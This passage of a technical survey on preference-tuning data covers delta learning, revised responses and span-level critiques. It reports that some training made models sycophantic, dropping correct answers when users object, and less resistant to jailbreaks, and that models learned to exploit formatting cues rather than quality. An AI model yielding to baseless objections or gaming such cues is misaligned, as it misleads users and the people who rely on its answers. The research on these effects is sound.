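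They also prove that delta learning can work in a simple setting where models answer yes-or-no questions. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and it answers yes to a question $x$ if $\theta \cdot x \geq 0$. The correct answers follow an ideal vector $\theta^*$. If the stronger teacher $\theta_c$ and the weaker teacher $\theta_r$ agree on a question, the student learns nothing from it. If they disagree, the student moves toward the stronger teacher's answer. Averaged over many questions, the student moves in the direction

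$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

This direction points partly toward $\theta^*$ whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate. For teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, the part along $\theta^*$ has length $0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$. The rest reflects differences between the teachers' errors, and training harms the student if these differences reinforce its own errors. Such harm is rare with thousands of dimensions and randomly chosen teachers. If the vectors have more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs would improve a student that is 80% accurate. Real models from one family are not random, however, and may share errors with the student or differ from each other in consistent ways.

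### Delta learning in released models

The developers of Olmo 3 used the method for two kinds of models. For Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, all pairs came from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Training an early version to imitate the larger model's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, but training it to prefer them to the smaller model's responses raised the score to 72.9. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM 3 as an earlier case of pairing models with different reasoning ability.

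Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, combines delta pairs with a similar number of pairs rated by GPT-4.1. In a test on an early version, preference training raised the average score from 51.9 to 57.6 with delta pairs, 57.4 with GPT-rated pairs and 60.4 with both. The developers conclude that the two sources complement each other. More than two thirds of the combination's advantage over delta pairs alone comes from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where the combination scored 66.9 and delta pairs alone scored 49.5. Without BBH, the advantage is about 1 point.

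### What else the model learns from the contrast

Later experiments are less favorable. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the scores that best explain the labels are

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$. Anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one raises the score, whether or not it makes the response better.

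Curci and colleagues calculated how easily a model can exploit such differences. If the two models show some habit at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, a rule that looks only at this habit identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the larger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they all have the same bias. When many models supply responses and a judge chooses between them, bullet points can appear in either the chosen or the rejected response.

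The researchers took a judged dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, kept its prompts, and replaced its responses with ones from fixed pairs of models. The judged data had raised the model's scores on four benchmarks by an average of 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered them by an average of 0.1. Six models from other families also gained less from a fixed pair than from judged data, or got worse. In training, the models learned to rank the fixed pairs much more accurately than the judged ones, but this did not lead to better benchmark scores. For one pair of generators, a simple program could tell chosen from rejected math solutions perfectly from formatting alone.

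Drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, increased the gains for three of the four models tested. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, which was well below the gain from judged data.

It is unclear why these results differ so much from those of Geng and colleagues. The two teams trained different models on different prompts, and Curci and colleagues did not retest the Qwen 2.5 pair that had matched Tülu 3. Response length could be part of the explanation. In the Qwen 2.5 pair's data, chosen responses were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average, whereas in Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The Olmo 3 developers had also found that chosen responses tended to be longer, and they removed chat pairs whose two responses differed by more than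 100 tokens (words or parts of words). But length can't be the whole explanation, because Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had little length bias and also did poorly.

The contrast can also teach a model habits that never appear in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". For Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Training on the delta pairs alone raised it to 35%, while training on the GPT-rated pairs alone caused less than half of the full increase. Reversing the delta pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%.

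The likely source is the larger Qwen3 model, which gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, though the researchers found no training example in which a model does so. In 15 models tuned on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the tuned models' rates. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

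The safety results are harder to interpret. Training on Geng and colleagues' best delta pairs lowered Tülu 3's average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, while training on the original judged pairs lowered it to 87.3. They suggest that the larger Qwen model passed on its weaker resistance to jailbreaks. However, training on responses from the two Llama models also made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak, even though the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one. This result better fits their other explanation, that the prompts shared by all these datasets caused the decline.

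### Whether responses must come from the model being tuned

Delta learning can produce large gains without on-policy data. The best Qwen pairs improved Tülu 3 by 6.2 points, although Tülu 3 wrote none of the responses. When Geng and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses with those of a smaller Llama model, the average rose by only 0.4 points. These results aren't a fair comparison of data sources, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been tuned extensively.

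A poor fit between data and model also does not explain Curci and colleagues' results. They included the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because the original dataset was designed for it, and some of the fixed pairs came from its own model family. The fixed pairs still produced no average gain.

On-policy data has an advantage that follows from their formula. If the same model writes both responses, its habits are equally common in both before the judge picks one. A habit can then become more common in the preferred responses only if the judge favors it or it correlates with quality. This could help explain why EuroLLM-9B gained more from pairs of its own responses than from pairs of another model's in the *CroCo* experiments. However, none of these experiments varied the source of the responses while keeping the difference in quality the same.

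The case for fresh responses is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the reward model's training data becomes outdated as the language model changes. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having a judge model rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time when both methods used a judge of the same size. Removing the separate reward model, which the experiment also did, may account for some of the gain.

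Developers can train on both kinds of data in turn. An early version of Olmo 3 Think scored 70.1 before preference training, 72.7 after training on delta pairs alone, and 71.9 after only reinforcement learning on its own responses. Training on delta pairs and then using reinforcement learning gave 74.1. Each score comes from a single run.

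## Training experiments with revised responses

Delta learning can also teach a model irrelevant differences between the two models that write the preference pairs. Revision leaves fewer such differences because a person or a model edits an existing response to improve it, and the new version becomes the chosen one. Nobody has to compare the two versions, so the method depends on the edits being actual improvements.

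### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had an Anthropic model revise its own responses. The model had learned from human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model how its response is harmful, and it writes a critique that mentions the neighbor's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model advises against the hacking. Each round of critique and revision used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and the next round started from the revised response.

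Four rounds of revision for each of 182,831 prompts produced 731,324 revisions. Bai and colleagues used supervised training to teach a model to imitate these revisions, along with helpful responses to ordinary prompts. They did not use the revisions as preference data, although each could have been paired with the response it replaced. The preference labels came from a separate step, in which the newly trained model wrote two responses to each prompt and a judge model chose the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues then trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

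Crowdworkers found the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on the judge model's labels then made it less harmful than both of the other models.

In the same project, reward models trained on human judgments scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. A model tuned on preference pairs made from these revisions would learn both changes.

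Skipping the critiques and asking directly for a revision lowered harmlessness scores for small models but hardly changed them for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original responses.

### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs by having a stronger model revise responses from the model being tuned. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), treats the original as the rejected response and the revision as the preferred one. They collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo revise them. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a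 student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying everything that needed no correction. About 29,000 pairs remained after they removed badly formatted revisions and those that changed the length too much.

Three other datasets used the same prompts. In the on-policy dataset, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The off-policy dataset used UltraFeedback's existing responses and judgments. In the third, the chosen response was always an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, and the rejected one was Llama's.

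The table shows how similar the two responses in a pair were. Word overlap is the share of distinct words and word parts in either response that appear in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other. The last two columns show the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions with known answers. The untuned model scored 41.45% on this set.

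| Dataset | Word overlap | Edit distance | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| On-policy judging | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Off-policy judging | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 |

The best result, 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison with unrevised answers is the most informative because the same two models supplied the text in both datasets. Every preference method tested on the unrevised answers lowered the score, while imitating the chosen responses raised it by 2.45 points. GPT-4 Turbo's greater ability therefore can't explain the gain from revisions.

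The advantage over on-policy judging is less certain. The revisions were extensive, changing more than a thousand characters on average, and they overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two responses from the same model overlapped with each other. The researchers also tested 18 saved versions from each training run and reported the best. More than half of the 7.65 points came from the 267 questions from a single trivia benchmark. On a later edition of the benchmark with different questions, the best gains were 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for on-policy judging. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model scores the responses, on-policy judging did better (7.63 against 5.08).

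### Why small differences help

A preference pair has one label, but its responses may contain hundreds of words. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which words deserve the credit or blame. A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over its words:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. DPO uses only the difference between the two responses' sums. Up to the first change, a revision and its original have identical terms, which cancel. After that, many words are still the same but follow slightly different text, so their terms only partly cancel. Two independently written responses usually diverge within a few words. DPO then raises the probability of nearly everything in one and lowers that of nearly everything in the other, although the preference may depend on a single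 sentence.

This seems to conflict with the theory that a reward model learns almost nothing from pairs with nearly identical features, but a good revision makes a large difference in quality with few other changes. *DCRM* (2025) uses this idea to propose a measure of pairs, which is high when a reward model scores the two responses far apart but they are similar in wording and in how likely the reference model is to generate them.

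In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested credit assignment more directly. They wanted Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. An editor, either a program or GPT-5, found the first violation in the model's reasoning and replaced as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continued from the corrected text, and the process repeated until the reasoning followed the instructions.

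The untrained model followed the instructions 13% of the time. Training it to imitate the complete corrected texts raised this to 40%. Learning only from the edited tokens raised it to 87%, and making new edits as the model improved raised it to 97%. The first two methods used the same texts, so the difference between their results suggests that it matters a great deal which words the model learns from. However, learning from the edited tokens makes the corrected words more likely without penalizing the original ones. Yakovleva and colleagues left training on the edits with DPO to future work. Violations of these instructions are also easier to locate than, say, the weakest paragraph of an essay.

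### When both responses become less likely

The main objection to very similar pairs is that training on them with DPO can make both responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, but it can also shift to responses that are the opposite of what the pair was meant to teach.

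They showed this with single-word responses. Each training run used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

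The cause lies in how a language model scores possible next words. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each possible next word as a vector $w$, and the word's score is the dot product $w \cdot h$. Training on "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$. Because both words are negative, the subtraction can cancel much of their shared negative meaning or even reverse it.

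In this invented example, a word's first coordinate is how negative it is, and its second is how common it is as a short answer. Training moves $h$ two steps in the direction $(2, 1) - (2.5, 0) = (-0.5, 1)$ and leaves the word vectors fixed.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (2.5, 0) | −2.5 | 10% | 0.2% |
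| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 5% | 76% |

"No" now has a much larger lead over "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen as intended. But the model usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's internal vectors:

$$S^+ \cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

$S^+$ is the sum of the vectors $h$ at each position in the chosen response, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different values of this measure. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher values. Edit distance did not predict this drop. Similar wording alone is therefore not a reliable warning sign, and developers who revise responses should check the pairs with the model being tuned.

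The effect can also undo safety training. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses in which a judge model preferred refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar prevented the drop. None of the pairs in the experiment included revised responses, so on-policy judging can cause the same problem when a model's two responses are alike.

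### Anchoring the two probabilities

Displacement could help explain why revisions gained only 0.55 points with DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of responses in new pairs during training and found that DPO made the chosen responses more likely at first, then less likely. These were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which were generally better than what the model being trained could write, so making them less likely was a mistake.

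Their solution, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), specifies which way each probability should move. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be $\beta$ times the change in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since the start of training. The two versions of the loss are

$$\text{APO-zero: } -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) \qquad \text{APO-down: } \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one's likelihood more. The table compares the losses for two models in which the chosen response has gained the same lead over the rejected one.

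| State of training | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: $r_w = 0$, $r_l = 0$ | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen up, rejected down: $r_w = 1$, $r_l = -1$ | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both down: $r_w = -1$, $r_l = -3$ | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO gives the last two states the same loss. APO-zero has a lower loss when the chosen response has become more likely, and APO-down has a lower loss when both responses have become less likely.

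Which version of APO works better depends on whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own. On the revisions, APO-zero produced the gain of 7.65 points, while APO-down lowered the score by 1.05. On the off-policy data, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses, APO-down raised the score by 2.70 points and APO-zero by 0.80. APO-zero still lowered the score by 1.70 points on GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers, so a better loss could not make up for all the irrelevant differences in those pairs.

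Meta dealt with displacement more simply, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It added a second term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely. It also excluded from the loss the special markers that structure a conversation. These markers appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO pushes their likelihood up and down at once, and the developers suspected that this caused the model to repeat itself or stop abruptly.

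### People as revisers

Llama 3's preference data included human revisions. Annotators compared responses from two models and rated how much better their choice was. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last.

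In the bread example, an annotator who picked B could add A's advice about freezing and reheating, which would produce the ranking edited B over B over A. Revising A instead would leave it unknown how the corrected A compares with B. However, edited B and A still differ in many ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report how much the edits improved the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the process seems designed to increase differences in quality, not to keep other differences small.

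In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used separate groups of annotators to write feedback and to edit responses. For each response, three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback, starting with a verdict such as "The response is mostly helpful". The researchers gave the three pieces of feedback that agreed most to a different annotator, who edited the response. They left out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful at all, because they needed a complete rewrite. The dataset contains feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

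Early in the project, many editors changed whatever they personally thought needed changing instead of following the feedback, and the team had these tasks redone. For 3,274 responses, the data includes both a bad edit of this kind and a good one. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. The researchers suggest that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. A developer who automatically labels every edit as better than its original would include such bad edits in the training data as improvements.

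Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses accordingly, so that the two could improve a third model's responses while it was in use. This was their main use of the edits, rather than as preference pairs. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that imitates them can get most words right by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or no edit. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning responses unchanged.

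The feedback seemed to help mainly on difficult prompts. On Arena Hard, the original responses of a Llama-based model scored 85.0. Editing them with feedback, before reinforcement learning, raised the score to 86.4, but a model trained to edit without feedback scored 84.5. These differences are about as large as the margins of error. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without feedback scored higher (67.4 against 64.4).

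For *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. Experts who later compared versions largely preferred other experts' edits to automatic ones, although automatic editing also showed promise.

### Edits that users make for themselves

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts because they need the result, so a developer can get revisions without paying for them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration that the model can imitate. It is also preferable to the original, so the two form a preference pair. The amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can reduce.

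Their theory assumes that users tend to edit toward better text. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns response $y$ into $y'$, and let $p^*$ be the probabilities of an ideal model. The assumption is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{p^*(y' \mid x)}{p^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model were eight times as likely to give the right cause of stale bread as the wrong one, users would correct the wrong cause eight times as often as they introduced it. Misra and colleagues prove that the pairs of original and edited responses then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a higher score for responses that need less editing. This justifies using DPO on these pairs, even though the model wrote only one response in each.

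Imitating users' revisions works poorly if users fix only some of the problems, because the model learns to keep the rest, and more data doesn't help. DPO can still learn from partial fixes which direction is better, but it needs data that covers the kinds of responses the tuned model might write. Learning from the cost works best when the cost is a simple function of the response.

The researchers tested imitation and DPO by having Qwen3-32B simulate users with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. These users edited summaries and emails written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A strong user applied every preference in each edit, while a weak user applied only some. The table shows how much a strong user then edited the tuned model's responses, measured as edit distance divided by response length. Lower values are better.

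| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation lost most of its benefit for summaries when the training data came from a weak user. DPO did better than imitation in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it made summaries worse than no training did. For summaries, combining the two losses, much as Meta did for Llama 3, worked far better than either alone. The combination did not help with emails, and when trained on a weak user's edits, it was no better there than no training. Real users may edit less consistently than a model that follows a written list of preferences.

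The researchers did not test reinforcement learning on the cost. Edit distance can also be a misleading cost. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o summarized an article about hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. By edit distance, one haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. In the bread example, replacing "dry air" with "starch crystals" takes few keystrokes but corrects the most serious error. Turning the advice into a list changes much more text but may hardly matter.

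### Effort and the reviser's style

A reviser reads one response instead of two, but writing the improvement can take a person a lot of work. Editors in the HelpSteer3 project lengthened coding responses by an average of 782 characters, about a third, probably because they added comments and handled cases the original had missed. The extra writing matters less when a model revises, because models write quickly. GPT-4 Turbo had to write a full response instead of a verdict, but the model being tuned had to write only one response per prompt.

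Using a single reviser for every pair creates a different problem, because the reviser's habits appear only in the chosen responses. In one example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The instruction to be more engaging may have encouraged the remark.

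If 10% of the original responses contain such a flourish and 50% do after revision, a rule based only on flourishes would identify the chosen response 70% of the time, by the formula that Curci and colleagues used for pairs from two fixed models. Keeping the rest of the text unchanged doesn't remove this bias, and can even make the habit a larger share of what the model learns, since fewer other differences remain.

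Small edits at least limit how much of another model's style the tuned model absorbs. Yakovleva and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate complete responses from GPT-5. The tuned model followed 92% of the instructions about reasoning, but its accuracy on a set of difficult math problems fell from 61% to 43%. When they trained only on the edited tokens, accuracy was 57% with fixed edits and 59% with edits renewed during training.

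Developers can reduce the remaining bias by using several revisers, or by telling a model reviser not to add length, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest. Every label assumes that the revision is better than the original. Developers can test this by showing annotators a sample of pairs without revealing which version is the revision, which takes one comparison per pair. If the annotators often prefer the original, the reviser is changing responses without improving them. One person's stylistic edits would bias a model meant for everyone, but they may be what an assistant that serves only that person should learn.

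## Training experiments with critiques of marked passages

A span-level critique records what was wrong with the original response, which a revision does not. Developers can use critiques to reward or penalize individual passages in reinforcement learning, or give the critiques to a reviser as instructions. Either use helps with credit assignment when most of a response is good. For example, *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that invented facts often make up only a small part of an otherwise accurate response.

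### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had a small model answer questions in a paragraph, using Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers, selected with a qualification test, marked three kinds of error in 2,853 training responses:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- claims that the passages contradict or do not support
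- missing information

They also wrote a corrected version of each response.

Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, so the researchers split responses into sentences, and sentences into clauses at each comma or semicolon. Annotators agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether a response was complete 85% of the time. About half the clauses had an error and three quarters of the responses were incomplete, so kappa would be roughly 0.66 for clauses and 0.60 for completeness. Both are above the 0.44 for OpenAI's annotators in 2020, although those annotators had a different task, comparing summaries.

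Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives every clause +1 or −1, the factual model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole response one score. The reward at word $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} w_k R_k(t) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(t)$ is the score reward model $k$ gives the clause, sentence or response that ends at word $t$, and zero if nothing it scores ends there. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

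The table applies these weights to response A about bread, leaving out completeness and the drift penalty. It assumes that the reward models detect the incorrect cause given in the first and last sentences, and the repetition in the last sentence.

| Clause ending in | Relevance | Facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "circulates dry air," | +0.3 | | +0.3 |
| "until it turns hard." | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
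| "avoids the problem," | +0.3 | | +0.3 |
| "has already hardened." | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| "draws out its water." | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The researchers used PPO, which credits each word with the rewards that come after it, compared with the reward predicted at that point. The penalty for the wrong cause in the first sentence therefore doesn't count against the advice that follows. If the only reward were the total of 0.4 at the end, it would count toward every word.

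Adding up rewards lets good passages outweigh a bad one. Without its last sentence, A would earn 1.2 even though it gives the wrong cause, while the correct but brief B would earn 0.8. Only the completeness score could reverse that order. Adding up rewards also favors long responses, because each additional relevant and correct sentence earns more reward. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, responses became about three quarters longer and copied large parts of the source passages.

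The weights also let developers choose what kind of response they want. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made responses about a third shorter, but less factual and less complete.

### What placing the rewards achieved

One of the team's experiments isolates the effect of where rewards are placed. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence:

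$$T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $T$ is the detector's score for the text so far. Over a whole response, these differences add up to the final reward, apart from a constant, so both versions had the same objective. The toxicity score was 0.192 for the untuned model, 0.130 for the model rewarded once at the end, and 0.081 for the model rewarded after each sentence. The model rewarded after each sentence also wrote more fluent text than the one rewarded only at the end. Annotators marked no passages for this experiment, so it supports rewarding parts of a response but not any particular way of finding the faulty parts.

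The question-answering experiment did use human marks. For comparison, the same annotators judged all six pairs among four responses to each prompt. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per prompt, so the two training methods had similar annotation budgets. In that time, annotators could compare four responses but mark and correct only one.

In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the model trained on marks made fewer errors of every kind than the one trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons had reduced factual errors but made responses more irrelevant or repetitive than before. Annotators found the response from the model trained on marks more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred it overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's response in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. This overall preference was much weaker, and with 200 questions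 it could easily be due to chance.

The reward model trained on comparisons was also poor, picking the preferred response only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% accuracy for the completeness model on its narrower task. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that long responses are hard to compare as a whole. The low accuracy also means that their experiment tested training on marked passages against an unusually weak use of comparisons.

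### Learning from marks without a reward model

A developer can also train on marked responses directly. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used about 59,000 translations in which professionals had marked errors for an annual competition. For a marked passage, training minimizes

$$-w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability the model gives to the whole passage and $w$ is the severity of the error: 5 for a major one, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Because $p_{\text{span}}$ is a product of word probabilities, the model can lower it by making a single word unlikely. If an annotator marks "because the dry air", the model can learn to avoid "dry" without learning to avoid "because". Training makes the text before the first error more likely and ignores unmarked text after it, since that text continues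 from a mistake the model should no longer make.

The researchers also added up the marks to score each translation, paired translations with different scores, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Both methods used the same annotations, but DPO did not use the locations of the errors. From English to German, an automatic error score fell from 4.20 to 2.94 with training on the marks, to 3.79 with DPO, and to 3.57 with training to imitate all the translations. From Chinese to English, training on the marks and DPO had nearly the same error score (4.09 and 4.07), but training on the marks did much better on a second quality measure.

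For German, training with the marks outperformed imitation. More than half of that advantage came from ignoring the text after the first error, and about a quarter came from penalizing the marked passages. For Chinese, ignoring the later text made little difference.

### Marks made by models

In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human annotators with GPT-4o. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and then quotes the passages it judges good or poor based on that critique. Words in good passages get a reward of +1, words in poor ones get −1, and all others get 0. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce such critiques and marks, and PPO uses the marks to tune another model.

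The table compares this with methods that use one judgment per response. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person.

| Training method | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Coding tests passed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6 |
| PPO with one score per response | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| PPO with marks, no critique | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| PPO with critique and marks | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

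Marks without critiques did worse than a single score on two of the three tasks, so more detailed rewards are not always better. On summaries, labeling individual words instead of passages did even worse (0.196), because GPT-4o labeled about 70% of the words, including many that had little to do with quality. Wang and colleagues argue that a wrong mark does more harm than a missing one because it trains the model in the wrong direction. Tuning still helped on general questions, even though their reward model found only 22% of the words that GPT-4o had marked as poor.

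Replacing GPT-4o's marks with human feedback on the summaries gave almost the same result (0.286). GPT-4o's annotations cost less than half a cent per response. Three people checked samples of the reward model's marks and accepted 82% to 94% of them, depending on the task. But accepting a proposed mark is easier than finding the fault independently, and people and models agree much less when they mark the same text separately.

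*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found an overlap of 0.36 between passages marked in separate rounds of human annotation, where 1 means identical marks. The overlap between people and four models ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. Because people agreed so little with each other, it is hard to say how much worse the models are. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) also found only moderate agreement between models and people on three marking tasks, but the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

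Some methods obtain rewards for parts of a response without asking annotators to mark passages. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes reward models that learn to score individual words from judgments of whole responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that scoring sentences instead of whole responses improved results on RewardBench by 2.7% on average. These methods have to infer which part of a response led to the preference, though an annotator could have marked it. Most such work tries to make rewards denser, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to which unit of text is meaningful and keeps training stable.

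### Rewriting one disliked passage at a time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used marks as instructions for revision. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reviews of restaurants and other businesses, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, with difficult questions GPT-4.1 had written about them. For one question, the model had to write a staff training program based on a customer's review. It wrote two responses to each question.

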